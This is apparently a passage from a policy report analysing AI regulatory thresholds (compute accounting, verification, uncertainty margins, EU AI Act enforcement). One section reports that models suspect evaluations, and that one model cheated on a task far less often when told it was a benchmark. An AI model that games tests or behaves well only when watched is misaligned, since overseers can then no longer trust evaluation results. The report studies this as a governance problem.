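Hooker says that lawmakers failed to explain their figures and doubts that anyone could have justified them. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so they cannot tell how much compute will produce a dangerous ability. The relationship between compute and ability is also changing, as better data and training methods let smaller models do what once required larger ones. Hooker's examples include Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

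This evidence is less direct than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore use more compute than its size suggests. Aya was also the newer model. The comparison shows that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability over time, which is a strong objection to a fixed compute threshold, but it is weaker evidence that compute fails to distinguish between models of the same generation.

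Hooker also argues that the thresholds miss known harms. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but both patterns appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that almost no existing model reaches must therefore rest on a belief about future dangers, and Hooker wants governments to say which ones. This is a reasonable demand, because otherwise nobody can judge whether 10^25 is too high or too low.

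### Why a filter needs less justification

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the role of compute thresholds as a first filter. A threshold used this way needs less justification than one used to make the final decision, because its mistakes do less harm.

If examining a model costs €5 million and finding a dangerous one prevents €1 billion of harm, examination is worthwhile when more than 0.5% of the models above the threshold are dangerous. If the law instead bans every model above the threshold, and each ban sacrifices €400 million of benefits, the ban is worthwhile only when more than 40% are dangerous. Evidence that 2% are dangerous would therefore justify examining the models but not banning them, since 2% is far below 40%.

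By this reasoning, the survey's definition of a justified threshold is too demanding for a filter. Lawmakers need to show only that enough models above the line might pose severe risks, not that they would. They don't have to justify choosing 10^25 over 2 × 10^25, but they do need evidence that the order of magnitude is right, and nobody published any when the figures were adopted. The EU threshold needs a stronger argument because it is more than a filter.

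Some defenders of compute thresholds no longer tie compute to a fixed level of danger. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. Hooker also proposes a relative threshold, which would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released that year and use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Either design would select some models every year, even if none of them were dangerous.

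The justification must then be that new dangers appear first in the most advanced models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this case on the grounds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that is right, a relative threshold will cover the first model with a dangerous capability, but it may not cover the smaller and cheaper models that acquire the same capability a year or two later, when the most advanced models have improved further.

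## Verifying that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold is verifiable if people other than the provider can establish whether a model has crossed it. The metric has to be measurable by a repeatable procedure, so that two observers with the same evidence reach the same answer. Someone other than the provider also needs access to that evidence. Schuett and colleagues' survey statement covers only access, so an expert could strongly agree with it and still doubt the quality of the measurements.

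A threshold can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, but if it keeps the records to itself, nobody else can verify its training compute. With a capability threshold, a developer could publish every test result and readers might still disagree about whether the results showed a "significant" increase in danger.

### Two ways to measure training compute

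Compute thresholds are the easiest type to verify, and some participants in the survey and consultation liked them for that reason. Erben and colleagues describe two methods of measurement. The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations.

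The parameter method starts from the design of the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

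Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues also did a detailed calculation that includes it and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple figure is only about 6% lower because most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000.

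The hardware method starts with the 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips Meta used, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours, to reach 3.8 × 10^25. That is plausible, since most large training runs take two to four months. If Meta's records showed that the run took only a week, at least one of the other figures would have to be wrong.

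An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips could still estimate the training compute by assuming utilisation of 20% to 60% and a run of two to four months. The estimate would range from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the outsider could be fairly confident that the model had crossed it, but couldn't tell whether it had crossed a threshold of 5 × 10^25.

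Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies report both figures and that regulators apply the threshold to their average. But their main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), while the guidance in their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If the two estimates were 0.85 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 0.992 × 10^25, just below it. Regulators could therefore disagree about a close case unless the law specified which average to use. The European Commission's guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, which is much larger than the difference between the two averages.

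### What counts as training

Deciding which operations to include is harder. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the parameters of the final model, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Failed experiments don't count under this rule, even though a company may learn a lot from them.

Reinforcement learning shows why the rule has a second part. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99.8% of the computation. The parameter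 formula also leaves out the computation used to produce attempts if "training tokens" means only the tokens a model learns from, whereas the hardware method includes everything the chips did.

The rule is harder to justify for synthetic data, which is training material generated by other models. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it, because a developer can reuse the data to train other models. But they acknowledge that Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory text, lists synthetic data generation among the methods that enhance a model's capabilities and so should count. Counting it would be hard in practice. A developer might keep the best of 10 generated answers or the best of 100, so the same piece of data could take ten times as much compute. UltraFeedback, a data set for teaching models which answers people prefer, draws on 17 different models, many of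 them from companies that had not disclosed their compute.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The proposed rule counts the computation the teacher uses to guide the student, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters guides a student with 20 billion through 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the teacher's guidance takes 8 × 10^24, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. If the teacher instead generated those 10 trillion tokens as a reusable data set, the rule would count only the student's 1.2 × 10^24. If the law also counted the teacher's original training, the student would probably be far above the threshold, although it could have much the same capabilities in all three cases.

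Developers can also merge models. If they specialise several copies of one base model and then combine them, Erben and colleagues would count the base model's computation once and add the computation spent on specialising each copy. They are less strict when a developer instead uses several models as parts of a single larger one. In that case they recommend counting only the model trained with the most computation, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this.

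Some accounting choices barely affect the total. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) published details of how it trained Tülu 405B to give answers that people prefer. One stage of that training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, so including it would add about a thousandth of a percent to the total. Erben and colleagues propose letting providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

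They prefer the hardware method as the main basis for regulation because it is simple and reveals little about how a company trains its models. But chip records don't cover work done on another company's chips. They also cannot easily separate the operations the law counts from those it excludes, so each exemption in the definition of training compute makes the total harder to verify.

### Checking a declared figure

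When a company declares its training compute, the regulator has to check the figure. A declaration made before training is a forecast based on the planned number of chips and their expected utilisation. The company has a final figure only when the run ends, typically two to six months later. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies notify the regulator before training and submit more detailed information afterwards, so that the regulator can compare the plan with the result.

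The easiest check is to compare the results of the two methods for estimating training compute. If they differ by more than a factor of ten, Erben and colleagues would treat this as evidence that the company has not complied. The regulator could also make its own estimate from the electricity used in training. EU regulators can already request much of the necessary information. But comparing the two methods is better at catching mistakes than fraud, because the company supplies most of the inputs. If a company whose true figure is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP understated its training time and its number of tokens by a third, both methods would give about 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP.

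Cloud companies could supply more independent evidence. They rent out many of the chips that AI developers use, and their billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Multiplying these figures by the chips' peak speed and a realistic utilisation rate gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. The evidence is less independent if the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or the same company. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies.

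The legal obstacles are harder to overcome. Erben and colleagues say the AI Act does not clearly give regulators access to cloud companies' data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on cooperation with countries such as the United States. Alternatively, a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm the figure.

Regulators could also check a developer's declared compute against the model's performance. Scaling laws predict how well a model should perform for a given amount of compute, so a model that performs much better than predicted would deserve a closer look. The discrepancy would not prove that the declaration was false, because better data or distillation could produce the same result.

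### Finding an undeclared run

If a company declares nothing, the regulator has no figure to check and must first find out who could have trained a large enough model. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. The 2023 US executive order included a version of this rule for foreign customers training highly capable models on American cloud services.

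A regulator could also track large computing clusters through company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. The same US order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. That limit would miss many clusters that could train a model past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About 3,200 H100s, roughly 3% of the reporting limit, would reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A lower limit would catch these clusters but would also cover many more, including some that companies use for other work.

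A map only shows who could have trained a model. To find out who did, a regulator may need help from employees, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. If the company sells the model in Europe, the regulator can also test it. There is much less evidence when a company uses a model only internally.

Many rules don't assign anyone to check whether a threshold has been crossed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 127 records of AI prohibitions and found that 56% did not mention who would notice a breach. Records that did name a body usually named an existing regulator. No record gave any of the nine dedicated AI regulators, including the EU AI Office, a duty to monitor a prohibition. This is a particular problem for red lines, because a ban on a capability has little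 effect if nobody checks whether systems have that capability.

### Verification between countries

Checking another government is harder than checking a company. Suppose two rival countries agree not to train any model using more than a certain amount of compute. Each may suspect the other of cheating, but neither will want foreign inspectors to copy its models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to verify such an agreement while keeping models, data and code confidential. They considered only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller projects would remain private.

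The countries would have to check that each declared use of chips was described accurately, that the declared uses accounted for all activity in known data centres, and that there were no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features built into chips could record what the chips do, and devices attached to the cables between chips could check the data passing through them. Sensors could measure a data centre's electricity use to estimate how much computation it had performed. Trusted computers would then repeat samples of the declared work. If the declared work accounted for only half of the estimated computation, the country would have to explain the rest. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

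Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but their reliability depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Technical methods could eventually provide stronger evidence, but developers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of them. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

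*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines the use of secure devices in AI chips to help enforce agreed rules. It notes that even working devices would not stop a country that makes its own chips from producing some without them. The technology would therefore work best where a few trusted manufacturers supply everyone, but the countries most able to break an agreement might depend least on those manufacturers.

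Baker and colleagues also distinguish verifying compliance with a rule from showing that the rule is useful. Even if inspectors proved that a model stayed below a compute threshold, they would need other evidence to conclude that it was safe.

### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds are more directly related to the danger but harder to verify. Much of the evidence comes from tests that companies run on their own models, often before release. Outsiders may see a summary without seeing the questions, the model's answers or the number of attempts it was allowed. An outside team that repeats the test after release may be testing a different version of the model, with different safeguards.

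Publishing more results would not help if the threshold were vague. Companies and researchers often use the word "uplift" for the extra success a person gains from a model's help, and a threshold might refer to "meaningful uplift". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2023 safety policy, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Suppose that a model raises the share of amateurs who complete a dangerous laboratory step from 5% to 8%. One evaluator could call this meaningful because the success rate has risen by more than half. Another could disagree because 92% of amateurs still fail. Both accept the same facts, so a threshold set at a 7% success rate would settle whether the model had crossed it.

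The UK government has recommended making thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them, which would avoid this problem. However, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if one company adopts less verifiable conditions for extra safeguards, its competitors will face pressure to do the same.

Pistillo proposes breaking dangerous capabilities down into the simpler skills that a model must have first, and asking standards bodies to agree on a list. Evaluators could then test for each skill directly, which would make results easier to compare across companies. However, a model with one of the skills may still be far from having the dangerous capability. The list would also need regular updates as researchers learned more about how models acquire such capabilities.

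Even with a precise test, outsiders can confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold more easily than they can confirm that it hasn't. If a model completes a dangerous task, it clearly has the capability. But a model with the capability may still fail because the evaluators prompted it badly, allowed too little time or didn't give it the right tools.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results also become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

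A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so whether the suspicion affects what it does matters more. Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining activity inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. Cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

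A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

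The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. But if a law capped this kind of cheating at 10%, the model would comply only when told about the test. That is a serious problem for thresholds based on behaviour, such as a red line against a model copying itself without permission. The results are weaker evidence of a problem for capability thresholds, because a model that behaves better during a test has not necessarily hidden what it can do.

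### Access for outside evaluators

In 2026, a few specialist organisations have much better access to advanced models than the public does. AISI tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It can also test models without some of their safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which the company's cybersecurity safeguards were switched off.

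Evaluators need access to a model without its safeguards to check a threshold defined by capability alone. A model with working safeguards may refuse to help with a cyberattack that it could easily carry out, so its refusal is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. If the law defines the threshold by capability and safeguards together, evaluators need to test the model with and without its safeguards.

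METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, contributes to both company and government testing. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 includes a section on METR's assessment of the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR also has a contract to help the EU AI Office with its methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The Commission can now demand access to models itself, so it no longer depends entirely on companies' cooperation.

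These arrangements largely meet the survey's definition of verifiability for the organisations involved, but everyone else must trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. Even with access, evaluators still have to work out which tests to run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for treaties on advanced AI, concludes that finding suitable methods for auditing models is still an open problem.

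### Why risk thresholds are hardest to verify

Risk thresholds are the hardest to verify because nobody can observe a probability directly. An evaluator can count chips or watch a model complete a task, but an estimate of risk also depends on assumptions about attackers and society's defences. Two teams with the same test results could therefore reach very different estimates.

Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a model is within a legal risk limit. Suppose a law limits the chance that a model causes a catastrophe to 1% a year, and the true chance is 5%. There is a 95% chance that the first year will pass without a catastrophe and, if the risk stays the same, about a 60% chance that the first ten years will.

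Pistillo reports that some critics of companies' safety policies have proposed numerical risk thresholds to make those policies more verifiable. A number makes it clear where the threshold is, but it doesn't help an outsider determine whether a model has crossed it, and Schuett and colleagues list the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk among the main obstacles.

Outsiders can still check parts of the estimate by repeating the capability tests, asking other experts to judge the assumptions about attackers, and varying those assumptions to see how much the estimate changes. If the estimate stays below the limit under every reasonable set of assumptions, they have some grounds for accepting it. If doubling the assumed number of attackers pushes it over the limit, they can report that the result depends on how many attackers there are, which nobody knows.

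## Allowing for uncertainty

A threshold allows for uncertainty if the way lawmakers set and apply it reflects how wrong the evidence could be. This differs from general caution. A lawmaker who chooses a low threshold because the public tolerates little risk would choose the same one even if the measurements were perfect.

Three kinds of uncertainty affect AI thresholds:

- Measurement error is the gap between the reported value of the metric and the true value. A company may estimate its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25.
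- Proxy uncertainty is doubt about whether the metric tracks danger. Even an exact compute figure doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.
- Uncertainty about harm is ignorance of how likely or how severe the harm would be. Evaluators may know what a model can do without knowing how many people would misuse it.

The usual remedy for uncertainty is a safety margin, which starts duties at a stricter value than the one at which lawmakers think danger begins. A margin works poorly against uncertainty about harm, but it works well against measurement error, because comparing methods shows how large the error tends to be.

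### The 30% allowance

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a provider to estimate training compute by any method if, in its best judgement, the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission also expects the provider to document its assumptions and uncertainties. It allows this margin partly because providers have to estimate compute before the main training run begins.

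Suppose a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP. With the permitted error of 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission, because the duty depends on the estimate itself, without the 30% added. The provider only has to monitor its compute closely, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or clearly will.

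This tolerance allows strategic estimates. A company whose true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 could estimate 9.5 × 10^24, which is within the allowance, and avoid notifying. It would be breaking the rules if it didn't believe the estimate, but its disbelief would be hard to prove.

The Commission could close this gap by requiring notification whenever the top of the range exceeds 10^25. The threshold for estimates would then be about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 ÷ 1.3), so any company whose true figure was above 10^25 would have to notify, provided its estimate was within the allowance. Some companies whose true figures were lower would also have to notify unnecessarily.

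### Where margins stop working

A margin of 30% is much smaller than the uncertainty about compute as a proxy. Later improvements can be worth up to 20 times more training compute. To cover those gains, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and many more models would then cross it. Carey (2025) reports in *Regulating Uncertainty* that about 25 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, while 63 were at the 10^24 level in December 2024. Even the lower threshold would miss a small model made dangerous by specialised training data.

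Adding a second metric is often a better remedy for a weak proxy. If a compute threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and a capability test also misses 20%, regulating models that meet either one would miss only 4%, if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, since a new training method could produce a model that uses little compute and also does unusually badly on the standard tests.

Nobody knows how large the margin for uncertainty about harm should be. Suppose a law limits the yearly probability of a catastrophe to one in 10,000, and analysts' estimates for a model range from one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, to one in 100, which is 100 times the limit. If the regulator uses the highest estimate to be safe, the most pessimistic analyst decides the outcome, and adding a more pessimistic analyst could change the result for another model. The analysts may also share a mistaken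 assumption, so the true risk could lie outside their range.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A regulator that cannot remove the uncertainty still has to decide whether to act. It can raise a false alarm by applying a precaution to a harmless model, or it can miss a dangerous model and apply none. One of these mistakes can do much more harm than the other.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. *M* is the harm that the precaution would have prevented, minus what the precaution would have cost. Applying the precaution carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Doing nothing carries an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The precaution is worthwhile when

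*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 19, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At 6%, the expected loss is 1.14 from doing nothing and 0.94 from acting, so the regulator should act even though the model is probably harmless.

The 5% rule can also determine the size of a safety margin. In the earlier poisoning example, a model crossed the capability threshold if more than 7% of amateurs completed a difficult laboratory step with its help. If 6% succeed in a trial of 400 amateurs and there is no other evidence, there is still about a 20% chance that the true rate is above 7%. Under the rule, a regulator should therefore treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The chance falls to about 5% only when the measured rate is close to 5%, so the margin should be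 about two percentage points below the threshold. A larger trial would justify a smaller margin.

Precautions that a regulator can later withdraw are easier to justify, because a false alarm does less harm. Suppose a permanent ban on a harmless model does 10 units of harm, a temporary safeguard does 1, and failing to restrict a dangerous model does 19 either way. The ban is then justified only if the probability of danger is above about 34%, while the safeguard is justified above 5%.

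One objection is that regulators don't know how harmful each kind of error would be. If a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability of danger is above 10%. If it is 999 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1%. The harm from a false alarm is also uncertain, since it may include delayed medical research. And if a regulator treats the possible harm from a miss as unlimited, following the rule would mean taking any precaution against any danger, however improbable.

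This is a strong objection to using the rule to calculate an exact threshold. The rule is still useful when it gives the same answer for every plausible estimate of how bad each error is. If evaluators agree that the probability of danger is at least 20%, the regulator only needs to know that a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to accept when the safeguard is cheap and the danger is a biological weapon.

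### What a clean test record shows

Evaluators may run a test many times without seeing a single failure. How much this shows depends on the number of trials. If a model fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. A bound calculated this way will be at least as high as the true rate in 95% or more of test series.

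Suppose a law allows a model to give dangerous help in at most one in 10,000 attempts. If the model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, 30 times the limit. A model that fails twice as often as the law allows has an 82% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a model complies takes about 30,000 trials if it never fails, and about 47,000 if it fails once.

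The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If evaluators write 300 requests and test 100 slightly reworded versions of each, the 30,000 trials may contain little more information than 300, which would support a bound of only 1%. The result won't apply to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when a request looks like a test.

A low average failure rate also doesn't show that a model can resist a determined attacker, because attackers choose requests that they expect to work and can keep trying. Even if they only tried at random, someone who made 30,000 independent attempts on a model with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

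### Certification by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning statistical tests of this kind into a legal certificate. A public authority would set the maximum acceptable failure rate and specify the conditions in which the system must work. The developer would then test random samples from those conditions and calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system would pass only if that bound was no higher than the authority's limit. Levy and Perl want the authority to set the limit publicly because choosing it is a value judgement, like deciding how many road deaths to accept when setting a speed limit.

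Their method is meant to avoid the need for huge numbers of trials. For a system that recognises pedestrians, the tester makes many random variations of an image, for example by adding glare or scratches, and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can use the curve to estimate how often this confidence would be high enough to count as a failure, even if no failure occurred in the sample. The tester then averages the results for many images and adds an allowance for sampling error.

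The estimate of rare failures therefore depends on the shape of the curve. The method checks whether the scores are normally distributed and transforms them if they are not. But when the input is text with random typing errors, language models' scores often fail the check even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in one exhaustive comparison. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of that size is 17 times a limit of one failure in 10,000.

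The allowance for sampling error is also demanding. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, which Levy and Perl describe as "notoriously conservative". To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on no more than one in 10,000 inputs, a developer would have to test about 150 million sampled inputs, even if none of them failed. Developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough because they cannot certify them.

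A certificate would apply only to the specified conditions. The samples have to represent those conditions, and the certificate lapses if real use changes. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and random sampling may miss a rare combination of inputs that causes a catastrophic failure. These assumptions are plausible for a braking camera, whose main hazards include sunlight and dirt. They are much less plausible for a general-purpose model that people can ask about anything, sometimes in order to cause harm. Levy and Perl list governing general-purpose models among the problems their proposal leaves open.

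### When a company cannot rule out danger

A threshold can also allow for uncertainty by changing what a company has to prove. Normally, a capability threshold applies only if there is evidence that the model has reached it. With a "cannot rule out" trigger, the company must add safeguards unless it has evidence that the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it.

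Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for them. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the report, Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

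The safeguards included separate AI models that checked requests and answers and blocked help with biological weapons. Anthropic also strengthened its protection against theft of the model. It expected the checks to require moderate extra computing and block some legitimate requests, and it could remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Because a false alarm would do little harm and a miss could do enormous harm, the precaution was worthwhile even if danger was unlikely. The same trigger would be harder to defend if it had kept the model off the market.

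Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between the scale of a tested model and the scale at which a model might reach a threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It instead required a case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

This approach became less informative as models improved. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it explained a rewrite of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic could add its own safeguards as a precaution, but it found that being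 unable to rule out a high risk was a weak argument for getting other companies and governments to act.

A "cannot rule out" trigger gives companies a reason to develop better tests, since a company whose tests are too poor to rule out a risk has to add safeguards. But it also gives them a reason to accept weak evidence of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. A law with such a trigger should therefore specify how strong the evidence must be and have someone other than the company judge it.

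The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer contains the general rule that Anthropic must treat a model as past a threshold unless it can show otherwise. It keeps the ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, for models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon. For each threshold, it also recommends that all developers be able to make a "strong argument" for safety, which it describes, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors do not. It does promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's assessment of the policy's rewrite, considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow.

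The new policy also allows for uncertainty by counting forecasts. Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated AI research if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026 because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders have no test result to check the forecast against.

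### Systemic risk as a label for ignorance

The EU's category of models with "systemic risk" may itself be a response to uncertainty. Carey argues that the term stands in for not knowing what general-purpose models might do, rather than marking a definite level of danger. In finance, systemic risk means that one failure could spread through the system, and past crises show how this happens. The corresponding harms from AI are more speculative. Carey likens the 10^25 threshold to an "empty formula-like obscurity", a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because it does not show which risks the law is meant to prevent.

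Much of this criticism is right. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" changes with the most advanced models of the time. A new model could therefore count as high-impact one year, while an equally dangerous model released a few years later would not. Carey adds that a code of practice, which AI companies helped draft, defines much of what systemic risk means. This could favour risks that are easy to measure. One draft listed risks to fundamental rights among those that providers could consider, rather than those they had to assess.

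Carey is less convincing in arguing that the compute threshold gives companies no certainty in advance, because a provider can calculate before training whether a planned model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The threshold makes it fairly clear who has extra duties, but not which dangers they should look for or how much risk is too much. Carey also objects that the threshold treats models below it as safe, but the Commission's power to designate such models partly answers this.

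A threshold that marks models whose risks are unknown can still be a reasonable filter, because tests and incident reports are a small burden compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model. But ignorance becomes a weaker reason for the threshold as evidence accumulates. If years of good tests showed that models just above 10^25 FLOP posed no serious risk, lawmakers could no longer justify the threshold by citing uncertainty.

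## Enforcing a threshold

Enforcement needs a rule clear enough for a court to decide whether a company broke it, and an authority with the power and staff to make companies comply. The survey's statement on enforceability was about the authority, so an expert could strongly agree with it and still think most proposed thresholds are too vague to enforce.

In the EU, providers of models above 10^25 FLOP had to notify the European Commission from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce this rule until 2 August 2026, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Until then, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, relied on technical talks with providers. It could not have fined a company that failed to notify, however obvious the breach.

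The Commission can now fine a provider that fails to mitigate systemic risk, but the Act does not say how much risk may remain. The Commission can therefore punish a missed notification more easily than weak safeguards, although weak safeguards are more dangerous.

### One model in the EU procedure

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The planned figure is above the threshold, so the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training will last for months. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, it must report the figure to two significant digits and describe the calculation.

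The law now presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the company expects the model to lack them, it can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its evidence may consist largely of forecasts, such as test scores extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the company to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools.

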